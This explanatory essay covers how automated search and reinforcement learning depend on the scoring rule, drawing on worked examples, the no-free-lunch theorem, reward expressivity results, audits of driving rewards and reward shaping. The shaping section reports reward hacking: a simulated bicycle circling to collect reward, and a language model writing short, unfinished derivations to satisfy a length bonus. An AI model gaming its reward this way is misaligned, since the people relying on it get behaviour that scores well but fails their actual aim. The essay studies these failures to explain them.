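# Why defining success is the hard part of automated problem-solving and creative search

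## How automated search works and what its designer must supply

In automated search, a computer program produces many possible answers to a problem, measures how good each one is, and builds new answers from the better ones. Engineers use it to design circuits and antennas, draw up timetables, fit formulas to data and write software. It suits problems where nobody knows how to write down a good answer directly, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

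Each possible answer is a candidate. The number or rank that a search gives it is its score, and whatever produces the score (a program, a trained model, a person) is the scorer. The loop runs like this:

1. Produce a first set of candidates, usually at random.
2. Score each of them.
3. Select some of them, with a preference for the better ones.
4. Make new candidates by altering or combining the selected ones.
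5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) gives nearly this procedure for the branch of the field in which the candidates are computer programs. It adds that the process is random and can never guarantee a result.

### Four delivery schedules

Suppose a depot has two vans and six deliveries, which take 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 minutes. A schedule is a string of six digits, one for each delivery in that order, and each digit names the van that makes the delivery. The scorer adds up the minutes for each van and reports the larger total, which is when the later van finishes. Lower is better. Here are four schedules to start from:

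| Schedule | String | Van 1 | Van 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 111222 | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| X | 121212 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Y | 221111 | 220 | 50 | 220 |
| Z | 112112 | 160 | 110 | 160 |

The next step is selection, which genetic programming usually does by tournament. A tournament draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them as a parent. Suppose the first tournament draws W and Z. Z wins, with 160 minutes against W's 180. The second draws X and Y, and X wins.

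Mutation makes a new candidate by changing one existing candidate. Flipping the first digit of X gives 221212, which moves the 20-minute delivery to van 2 and raises the score to 170, which is worse than X's score. No single flip improves X. The closest is moving the 30-minute delivery, which only swaps the two vans' totals.

Crossover makes a new candidate from parts of two or more existing ones. Cut X and Z after the second digit, join the front of X to the back of Z, and the child is 122112. Its vans work 130 and 140 minutes, so it scores 140. No schedule can do better, because 270 minutes of work leaves one van with at least 135 and every total is a multiple of ten. But cut the same two parents after the third digit and the child is 121112, which scores 170, worse than either parent. (Whether crossover works in general is a long-running dispute.)

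Neither tournament used the size of the winning margin. The same schedules would win if the minutes were converted to hours, squared, or replaced with the ranks 1 to 4. If each tournament draws two different schedules from the four, X wins half of the time, Z a third, W a sixth and Y never, and any rescaling that keeps the order leaves those chances unchanged. Poli and colleagues count this as an advantage because one extraordinarily good candidate cannot flood the next generation with its children, but it also means that a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one.

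Other selection rules do use the margins. Under fitness-proportionate selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so the minutes must first be converted into a score where more is better. If the designer subtracts them from 300, X has a 31% chance on each draw and Y has 16%. Subtracting them from 230 keeps the schedules in the same order but gives X 38% and Y 5%. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to get the distances between candidates right. Tournaments are easier to set up because someone only has to decide which of two candidates is better.

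### The same loop in other fields

One example of automated search is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland set out in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) established the version that evolves programs. In this version, a candidate is usually a tree. The formula max(x+x, x+3*y), for example, has "max" at the root and a branch for each of its two arguments. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from the other, and mutation replaces a branch with a randomly generated one.

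Reinforcement learning has the same parts. The candidate is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and the score is the reward the policy collects over a trial. Most methods keep one or a few policies and adjust them so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This adjustment serves as both selection and variation, and it generally depends on the size of the rewards as well as their ranking.

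In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a large language model receives earlier candidates and their scores and writes a new candidate, often a piece of code. A scorer runs the code, and the better candidates go into later prompts. The model replaces hand-written rules for mutation and crossover, but the designer must still supply the scorer.

### What the loop leaves open

The designer has to decide how to write down a candidate, how to score it, and how to combine two candidates, because the five steps don't specify any of these.

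The representation is the way candidates are written down, and it limits what a search can find. The delivery strings record which van takes each parcel but not the order of the stops, so searching over them cannot find a better order. Poli and colleagues give the mathematical example of programs built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, the variable x and the constants 0, 1 and 2. These programs can never equal the exponential function exactly, but they can often approximate it well enough.

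The combining rule has to fit the representation. Two delivery strings can be cut at any point and recombined into a legal schedule. If a schedule were an ordered list of stops, cutting and joining two lists could send a van to one customer twice and skip another. In genetic programming, crossover can put any branch into any slot, so designers normally choose functions that accept any value a branch might return. A common example is "protected" division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

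The representation determines which candidates are possible, and the scorer contains nearly all the information about which of them the designer wants. In an example from Poli and colleagues, the same electronic components could make a circuit that amplifies a signal or one that suppresses its low frequencies, and only the score steers the search to the amplifier. They call the scoring rule the fitness measure and describe it as the primary and often the only way of stating what the problem requires.

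The scorer also has to be fast. Poli and colleagues recommend populations of at least 500 and runs of ten to fifty generations, so a fifty-generation run requires at least 25,000 scorings, each of which may involve many test inputs. Even a designer who knows exactly what she wants can rarely make that many judgements herself, so she writes down a rule instead, and the rule may not match what she wants.

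The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not she has written it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity that she uses in its place. The dispatcher at the depot presumably wants parcels to arrive while customers are at home, frozen food to stay frozen, and drivers to be willing to come back tomorrow. The scorer measures only when the later van finishes, so a 140-minute schedule could get a perfect score and still fail to do what the dispatcher wants. On many days the proxy and the goal will agree closely enough, but a search keeps whatever scores best, even where the two disagree. Goodhart's law describes this problem in general terms, as the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it is made a target.

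### The no-free-lunch theorem

Designers cannot avoid any of this work by finding a search method good enough for every scorer, because no such method exists. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions.

In symbols, let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A scoring function f assigns a score in Y to every candidate in X, and there are |Y|^|X| such functions. A search method a looks at the candidates it has tried and their scores, and picks an untried one. Write d for the list of scores after m different candidates, and P(d | f, m, a) for the probability that method a produces exactly that list on function f. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂ and any list d,

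Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list, such as the best score so far, therefore has the same average for both methods.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint) shows why with a small case, a table of all sixteen functions that assign 0 (failure) or 1 (success) to four candidates. Whichever candidate a method tries first, eight of the sixteen functions give it a 1. Of the other eight, four give a 1 to whichever other candidate the method tries next. So every method has succeeded on twelve of the sixteen functions after two tries, however it chooses its candidates. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) relays Joseph Culberson's explanation that averaging over all functions amounts to drawing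 each candidate's score at random when the method first tries it. Earlier scores then carry no information about later ones.

Averaged over all possible problems, a method that always steps to a better neighbour does no better than one that always steps to a worse neighbour, and neither beats random guessing. Wolpert and Macready conclude that success on a few sample problems is weak evidence about other problems.

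It does not follow that search is useless in practice. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses, the uniform average is a mathematical tool and nobody has to believe that real problems arrive that way. If P(f) is the probability of actually facing the scoring function f, the probability that method a produces the list d is

Σ_f P(f) · P(d | f, m, a).

One factor describes the world and the other describes the method. A method does well when it gets good results on the functions that actually occur, so it must suit the structure of the problems it is used on.

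Igel and Toussaint show that, when the scoring functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie on that set if and only if shuffling a function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. Delivery problems do not meet this condition. In the example, moving one parcel changes the score by at most 70 minutes, while scores range from 140 to 270. Shuffling the scores over the 64 possible strings could make two neighbours differ by 130 minutes, which no delivery problem of this kind allows. Neighbouring schedules have related scores, and a search can exploit that.

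This problem is too small to show the gain. Eight of the 64 strings have the best score, 140. Igel and Toussaint give (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) as the average number of tries needed to find one of the n best among |X| candidates when the scores have no usable structure, which here is 65/9, or about seven. With forty deliveries there are about 1.1 trillion strings. If eight of those were best, blind trial would need about 120 billion tries on average.

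Researchers still disagree about what the theorem implies for designers. Wolpert and Macready hold that a designer must know a problem's structure and build it into the method; it isn't enough that the structure exists. McDermott replies that general-purpose methods may already have it built in, because for decades researchers have kept the methods that worked on problems they cared about and dropped the rest. He notes that simple hill-climbing beats random search at finding the string with the most ones, yet nobody would call hill-climbing specialised to that puzzle. His account fits ordinary practice better, though it rests on an informal notion of which problems people care about.

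The theorem applies once a scoring function, f, has been chosen, and doesn't address whether f is the right one. A method perfectly suited to the wrong f will find the wrong answer sooner. Faster computers also shorten the search without correcting f. This suggests a claim to test, that deciding what counts as success is harder than searching for it. Factoring large numbers is an obvious counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a 600-digit number with one multiplication, so success is clearly defined, but finding the factors can still be infeasible.

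## Turning an aim into a number

Most aims, unlike factoring, don't come with a ready-made scorer. Before a search can improve a driving program or a delivery schedule, somebody has to turn "drive well" or "run the depot well" into a number. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume that this is possible for any aim, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the learner receives step by step.

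Under the hypothesis, a designer must use one number, add it up over time, and average the total over chance outcomes. Each of these requirements rules out some aims that people might reasonably have.

### Two lamps

Most rewards in use are Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and the action the learner takes in it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some simple tasks have no such reward. In one example with two states and two actions, the task is to take a different action in each state.

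Picture a robot that goes back and forth between a left room and a right room, setting the lamp in each to red or green. The designer wants the lamps to have different colours and doesn't care which room gets which. The reward can depend only on the room and the colour, so it consists of four numbers: L_red, L_green, R_red and R_green. One round of both rooms earns

- L_red + R_green or L_green + R_red, if the colours differ;
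- L_red + R_red or L_green + R_green, if they match.

The two totals on the first line add up to the sum of all four numbers, as do the two on the second line. So whatever numbers the designer picks, the totals on the first line can't both be higher than both totals on the second.

The difficulty disappears if the robot can see the other lamp, because the designer can then give a point whenever the colours differ. Abel's group later fixed the example this way, by adding information to the state. But the designer has to know which information to add.

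Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. People's aims are not random sets of behaviours, so we can't infer from this how often the problem comes up in practice. Another of their results is more worrying for a designer. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

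### When one number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which aims a Markov reward can express. They treat an aim as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the learner observed and did. The preferences also cover lotteries, in which chance decides which history happens. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

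- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
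- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They guarantee a number for each whole history. The last one lets the designer break that number up into rewards for single steps:

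u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Here, t is a step, h is the history that follows it, u is the value of a history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is the step's discount factor for what comes later.

Under this last condition, an extra step at the start can shrink the gap between two continuations but cannot reverse their order. The lamps violate it, because green is better on the right when the left lamp is red, and red is better when the left lamp is green.

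An ordinary limit on damage violates independence. Suppose the depot's owner wants as many deliveries as possible, with an average of at most one damaged parcel a day. Plan A delivers 10 parcels a day and damages 1. Plan B delivers 20 and damages 2, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the depot closes on half of all days, at random. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries and half a damaged parcel a day. Plan B averages 10 deliveries and one damaged parcel, which is within the limit, so B is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages can violate both independence and continuity.

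Completeness fails if two goods cannot be compared at all, and some philosophers think this is true of justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection, arguing that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that exclude incomparable values and values without a common measure.

Bowling and colleagues neither endorse nor reject the hypothesis. Readers who consider a damage limit a sensible aim will count the result against the hypothesis, while those who think rationality requires the conditions will say that the owner should reconsider. The paper also gives an efficient procedure for building a reward from preferences that meet the conditions. To use it, a designer has to answer questions like "what risk of a crash makes a trip not worth taking?", which people who write rewards by hand also answer, often without noticing.

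### The price of a crash

Suppose a driving score gives one point for each kilometre of progress and subtracts 50 points for a crash. A car that stays parked scores zero. The trip is 10 kilometres long, and any crash happens halfway. A successful trip then scores 10, and a trip with a crash scores 5 − 50 = −45. If q is the chance of a crash, driving and staying parked have the same average score when

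10(1 − q) − 45q = 0,

which gives q = 10/55, or 2 in 11. Eleven such trips cover 100 kilometres and include two crashes, so the break-even rate is one crash every 50 kilometres. A search using this score would favour a car that crashes every 60 kilometres over one that stays parked.

A crash penalty of 50 points only cancels the reward for 50 kilometres of progress, though it may have looked severe to the designer. If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 500,000 points.

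In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this check on published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They had enough information on nine of these to compare a parked car with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed scored higher.

The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, it subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, crashing at the halfway mark earns about 501 points and staying parked earns none. A 2020 reward by Wang and colleagues also wrongly scores crashing above staying parked. It subtracts 50 points for the crash, but a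 parked car ends up at about −3,711, mostly because it loses points every second for not moving at the desired speed.

In the other two papers, a parked car outscored a crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. One of the two rewards, from Isele and colleagues' 2018 paper on crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful four-second crossing scores 0.8, a collision halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. Crossing and waiting therefore break even when the chance of a crash is (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about one in six, which is equivalent to a collision every 110 metres.

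The strictest of the nine rewards broke even at about one collision per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the speeds and route lengths, they ignored the discounting of later rewards that most of the papers used in training, and one of the seven papers that failed the first comparison was about a racing game. But no plausible change in route length would close a 2,000-fold gap. A better defence of the low penalties is that a learner that still drives badly will stay still if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

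Each term in the score must measure the right thing, as well as have the right weight. Suppose progress is scored as the fraction of the route covered. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Leaving a term out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If the score omits passenger comfort, for example, it doesn't penalize hard braking.

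One way to set the weights is to convert everything into money, which makes the trade-offs explicit. Some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Others, such as the price of a passenger's fear, somebody still has to set. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), published after the audit, still lists combining the objectives of driving and resolving conflicts between them among the main difficulties. It adds that the right balance varies with region, weather and type of road.

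### Keeping the objectives apart

A designer can also refuse to add the objectives together. One candidate dominates another, in the sense named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The search discards dominated candidates and keeps the rest. Here are five imaginary driving policies, with lower numbers better in both columns:

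| Policy | Average trip (minutes) | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 |
| B | 25 | 2 |
| C | 26 | 3 |
| D | 34 | 1.8 |
| E | 40 | 1 |

B is faster than C and crashes less, so the designer can discard C without deciding how many minutes a crash is worth. Nothing dominates any of the other four.

Choosing among A, B, D and E is harder. Suppose the designer counts each crash per million kilometres as w minutes. Policy A has the best total if w is below 2.5, B if it is between 2.5 and 15, and E if it is above 15. D never has the best total, since it beats B only when w is above 45 and E only when w is below 7.5. Yet a designer who wants trips under 35 minutes and fewer than two crashes per million kilometres would pick D. Keeping the objectives separate therefore preserves candidates that a weighted sum would discard.

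It can also express more tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic behaviours, some collection of several Markov rewards picks out exactly that set. For the two lamps, it is enough to count red and green lamps separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues point out that expressing these extra tasks requires breaking at least one of their five conditions.

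Dominance does not settle a tournament between A and B, so the search still needs another rule to decide which becomes a parent, and someone must eventually choose one policy to drive the car. Knox and colleagues see a practical benefit in postponing that choice, because an operator can change the weight on fuel when the price of petrol changes without retraining the policy. Their checks then apply to whatever weights the operator picks.

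### How people write rewards

Eight of the teams behind the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. Many of the rewards also paid for behaviour that the designer expected to help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. (The next section deals with such shaping rewards.)

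Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 experts design rewards for an agent in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could.

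Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best possible policy did not solve the task. The task had a clear aim and was set in a toy world. In their own experiments there, Booth and colleagues used rewards made up of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The study traces many of these mistakes to a misunderstanding of what a reward is. The experts tended to grade each situation by how good it seemed, but the algorithm adds the grades up. For example, suppose a designer gives 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. The order looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward never eats. An agent that stays by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty collects roughly 160 points in 200 steps. An agent that walks back and forth between food and water collects roughly 140,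 because it is thirsty on every walk back.

Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, meaning it worked less well with algorithms or settings other than those they had tuned it on. In separate experiments, they took rewards from a pool of 5,196 for the same grid world and ranked them by how well the resulting agents did at the real task. When they changed the algorithm, its learning rate or how heavily it discounted later rewards, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. An agent's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the reward it was trained on describes the task.

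The study tested only thirty people on one grid, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But people would probably do no better on real tasks, which have more terms to weigh and no answer key. Booth and colleagues could count the mistakes only because they had a separate measure of success, the number of steps without hunger.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over writing the scoring rules. Eureka, an early and influential system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an LLM to search over scoring rules written as code. Testing each rule means training a full policy on it.

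Such a search cannot use the rewards to judge one another:

1. Suppose the model writes two rewards. The policy trained on the first collects 400 points, counted by the first reward. The policy trained on the second collects 9,000, counted by the second.
2. These totals are not comparable. If the model multiplied every number in the first reward by 100, its policy would collect 40,000 points for exactly the same behaviour.
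3. Counting both policies by the first reward would favour the policy trained to maximise it, and counting by the second would have the opposite bias.
4. The system therefore needs a measure that belongs to neither reward, such as the share of trips that reach the goal without a collision.
5. The rewards that survive are those whose policies do well on this outer measure. If the measure omits something the designer cares about, nothing in the selection protects it.

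Rewards that a program learns from people's comparisons need an outside check for the same reason.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated robot that has to cross a crowd. Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, so the system evaluates them in stages. It starts with eight candidates and no training. It ranks recorded journeys by a fixed rule that puts success first, progress second and avoiding collisions third, then checks how closely each candidate reproduces that ranking. After ten generations of rewriting, the system trains small policies for 8,000 steps each and shows the language model their success rates, collisions and other measurements. It trains full policies, for ten million steps each, only in the last three rounds.

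Zhao and colleagues compared EvoNav's reward with the hand-written reward of an earlier system, CrowdNav++, using the same policy architecture. When the simulated pedestrians could change direction unpredictably, EvoNav's reward raised the robot's success rate from 89.35% to 93.22% and lowered its collision rate from 7.88% to 4.47%. They also ran Eureka themselves on the same task, and its success rate was 86.71%, lower than with the hand-written reward. The paper presents EvoNav as clearly the best of these methods.

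But the robot's intrusion ratio, which measures how much of the time it moves into places where people are about to walk, got worse. It rose from 4.18 to 7.71, and from 3.06 to 8.89 with more predictable pedestrians. The robot hits fewer people but gets in their way more, so neither reward's policy is better on every measure. Zhao and colleagues treat success, collisions and timeouts as main measures and intrusion as secondary. By that ranking EvoNav's reward is better, but a hospital that wanted a robot to keep out of its patients' way might prefer the old one.

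## Scores that guide a search and scores that mislead it

A score must rank the best candidate first, and it must guide the search towards success while every candidate found so far is still bad. The driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car failed the first requirement. But a score can meet that requirement perfectly and still give the search no guidance.

Suppose a program has to find a secret string of 40 bits, and the scorer gives 1 point for the right string and 0 for any other. There are about 1.1 trillion possible strings, and a wrong guess rules out only itself, so the program needs about 550 billion tries on average. If the scorer instead counts how many bits are right, the program can start with any string, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. It will then find the string after at most 41 scorings. Both scorers give the right string the highest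 score, but only the second gives wrong strings higher scores for having more correct bits.

Factoring by trial division is like the all-or-nothing case, because a failed division gives no hint of whether a true factor is close by.

### When every attempt scores zero

In reinforcement learning, a sparse reward is one that almost never arrives. Sparse rewards cause trouble when researchers train language models on hard problems. The common methods sample several answers to the same question and train the model to favor those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above the average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a question contributes nothing to training under three standard methods or the paper's own.

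*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and although the training run was stable, the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. The reward also came only once per attempt, so it did not show which of the roughly ten commands had mattered. Besides the sparse reward, the run was handicapped by having only about 280 bugs to learn from.

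Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested possible remedies for zero rewards on a puzzle. A small language model had to list the path from the centre of a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a named end node. The model never got this right, so its reward was always zero. Four training methods left it at zero, including two that score the intermediate steps of an answer. Those two score a step by whether it makes a correct ending more likely, so when no ending is ever correct, every step also scores zero.

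The pair then had stronger models complete the partial answers, which produced non-zero grades about half the time. The small model still failed, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters. Mixing in an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to the all-or-nothing scorer. Networks with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and stop. An easier problem seems to guide the search only if the method that solves it also works on the hard one, though the evidence comes from one model on one puzzle.

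### Paying for progress

A designer can also leave the problems unchanged and add rewards for behaviour that should lead to success, such as the earlier rewards for keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and completed the rest without being penalised.

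Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four places in a row with the goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move to the right between the four places, so a step right now earns 2 and a step back still costs 1. Compare these rides:

- straight to the goal: 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106;
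- one step right, one step back, then straight to the goal: 2 − 1 + 106 = 107;
- k such detours, then straight to the goal: 106 + k.

Each detour adds one point to the agent's total, no matter how many it has already made. Raising the prize at the goal would not discourage detours, because the agent still collects the prize after any finite number of them. Without the shaping reward, each detour would lower the agent's total by 2 points.

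### The potential-based repair

The paper that Klassen's slides explain is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. Moving from s to s' then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

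To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted extras:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

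In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 points for a step right, but a step back now subtracts an extra 3, so a detour again loses 2 points.

The potential must be zero at the end of a run. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this also applies when a time limit cuts the run short. Otherwise an agent that is in a promising state when time runs out keeps a bonus for it, which can change which policy is best.

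*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for every Φ, including useless ones, so someone must still choose a good one. The natural choice is the total reward a perfect agent would collect from each state onwards. With that potential and the right starting estimates, an agent could tell good actions from bad ones by looking one step ahead, but anyone who knew those totals would already have solved the problem.

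Designers therefore estimate them. For a grid on which 80% of attempted moves go the right way, Klassen gives the original paper's estimate as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. This estimate depends on knowing where the goal is and having no walls in the way.

Even the perfect potential can fail to guide an agent. When Müller and Kudenko used it on a 25-by-25 grid, agents that started with an estimate of 1 or −1 for every action had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, while an agent that started with 0.01 learned quickly. Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential, Φ, to the agent's initial estimates. Shaping of this kind is in effect a first guess, which later experience can correct.

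A bad guess at Φ mostly just slows learning. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned Φ from a model's judgements of which of two images was closer to the goal. In one test, they replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set, and trained a simulated robot arm to open a door. Labels that were always wrong slowed early learning, but the arm still learned the task. Clear gains in speed began at 60% accuracy. On a button-pressing task, by contrast, a hand-written reward that was not potential-based could leave the arm with a worse final policy.

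*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics work has shaped rewards without the guarantee, which suggests that a careful designer can often succeed without it. When shaping fails, the search may settle on answers that have only the form of good ones. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried 50 machine-written shaping rewards on a language model, and three did much worse than the basic rewards alone. One of the three gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and subtracted 1 point for any other length. The model learned to write short, unfinished derivations.

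### A four-bit trap

The circling bicycle got a high score for the wrong behaviour, but a deceptive score can rank the right candidate highest and still lead the search away from it. The standard small example is a trap function on four bits, in which 1111 scores 4 and any other string scores 3 minus the number of ones it contains.

A hill climber searches by checking every string one flip away and moving to the best one if it scores higher than the current string. It might start at 0110, which has two ones and scores 1.

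1. The neighbours 1110 and 0111 have three ones and score 0. The neighbours 0010 and 0100 have one and score 2. The climber moves to 0100.
2. From 0100, a flip leads to 1100, 0110 or 0101, which score 1, or to 0000, which scores 3. It moves to 0000.
3. All four neighbours of 0000 score 2, so the climber stops.

The search has improved its score at every step but ended as far as possible from the answer. Of the 16 possible starting strings, only 1111 and the four strings with three ones lead to the right answer.

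Longer traps are much worse. Make the string 40 bits long, with 40 points for all ones and 39 minus the number of ones for everything else. Only 41 starting strings now lead to success, or one in 27 billion. A typical climb takes about 20 steps, with 40 neighbours to score at each, so a climber that restarts at random would need some 21 trillion scorings on average. Blind guessing without repeats needs 550 billion. On this problem, following the score is about 40 times worse than ignoring it. (Novelty search, which rewards candidates for being different, is one response to deception.)

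### Predicting difficulty from the landscape

Researchers often picture these problems as a fitness landscape, an idea the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each candidate is a point on the landscape, its neighbours are the candidates one mutation away, and its height is its score. An all-or-nothing score makes a flat plain with a single spike. The trap is a broad hill that rises to the wrong summit, with the highest peak alone on the far side. The delivery schedule that no single flip could improve was a local peak.

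The landscape depends on the mutation rule as well as the score. If a mutation could flip all four bits at once, 0000 would be next to 1111 and the trap would be harmless. A designer can therefore sometimes remove deception by changing the mutation rule instead of the score.

It would be useful to predict how hard a search will be by measuring its landscape. *Effective Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems* argues that the difficulty depends less on the number of peaks than on how closely the scores of nearby solutions are related and how a population moves across the landscape. Early theorists had assumed that more peaks made a search harder.

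Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a single number in 1995, the fitness-distance correlation. Take a set of candidates, and let F be their scores and D their distances from the best solution, counted here in bit flips. Then

FDC = C_FD / (σ_F σ_D),

where C_FD is the covariance of scores and distances and the σ's are their standard deviations. If higher scores are better, the ideal value is −1, because the score rises steadily as the distance shrinks. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) gives Jones's rule of thumb: −0.15 or below is easy, 0.15 or above is deceptive, and anything in between is hard.

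The rule works on the examples so far. Counting correct bits gives a correlation of exactly −1, the all-or-nothing score on 40 bits gives almost exactly 0, and the four-bit trap gives 0.34. *Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Random Satisfiable 3-CNF Formulas* (2017) proves that the correlation can also help in a less artificial case, the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. With enough conditions per variable, scores and distances are strongly correlated and no single flip is misleading. The paper uses this to show that the algorithm performs well.

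But the correlation between score and distance from the answer can be badly misleading, because it averages over all candidates and can miss the narrow path a search takes. For example, a score could give each 40-bit string one point per zero, except for the 41 strings made up of any number of ones followed by zeros (from all zeros, through 1000… and 1100…, to all ones). Those score 40 plus their number of ones, so all ones is best, with 80. Among the other trillion strings, a higher score always means a greater distance from the answer, so the overall correlation is almost exactly +1. Yet a hill climber always succeeds in fewer than 80 steps. It removes ones until it reaches one of the special strings, then adds ones along that path to the top. Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith discussed such "ridge functions" in 1998.

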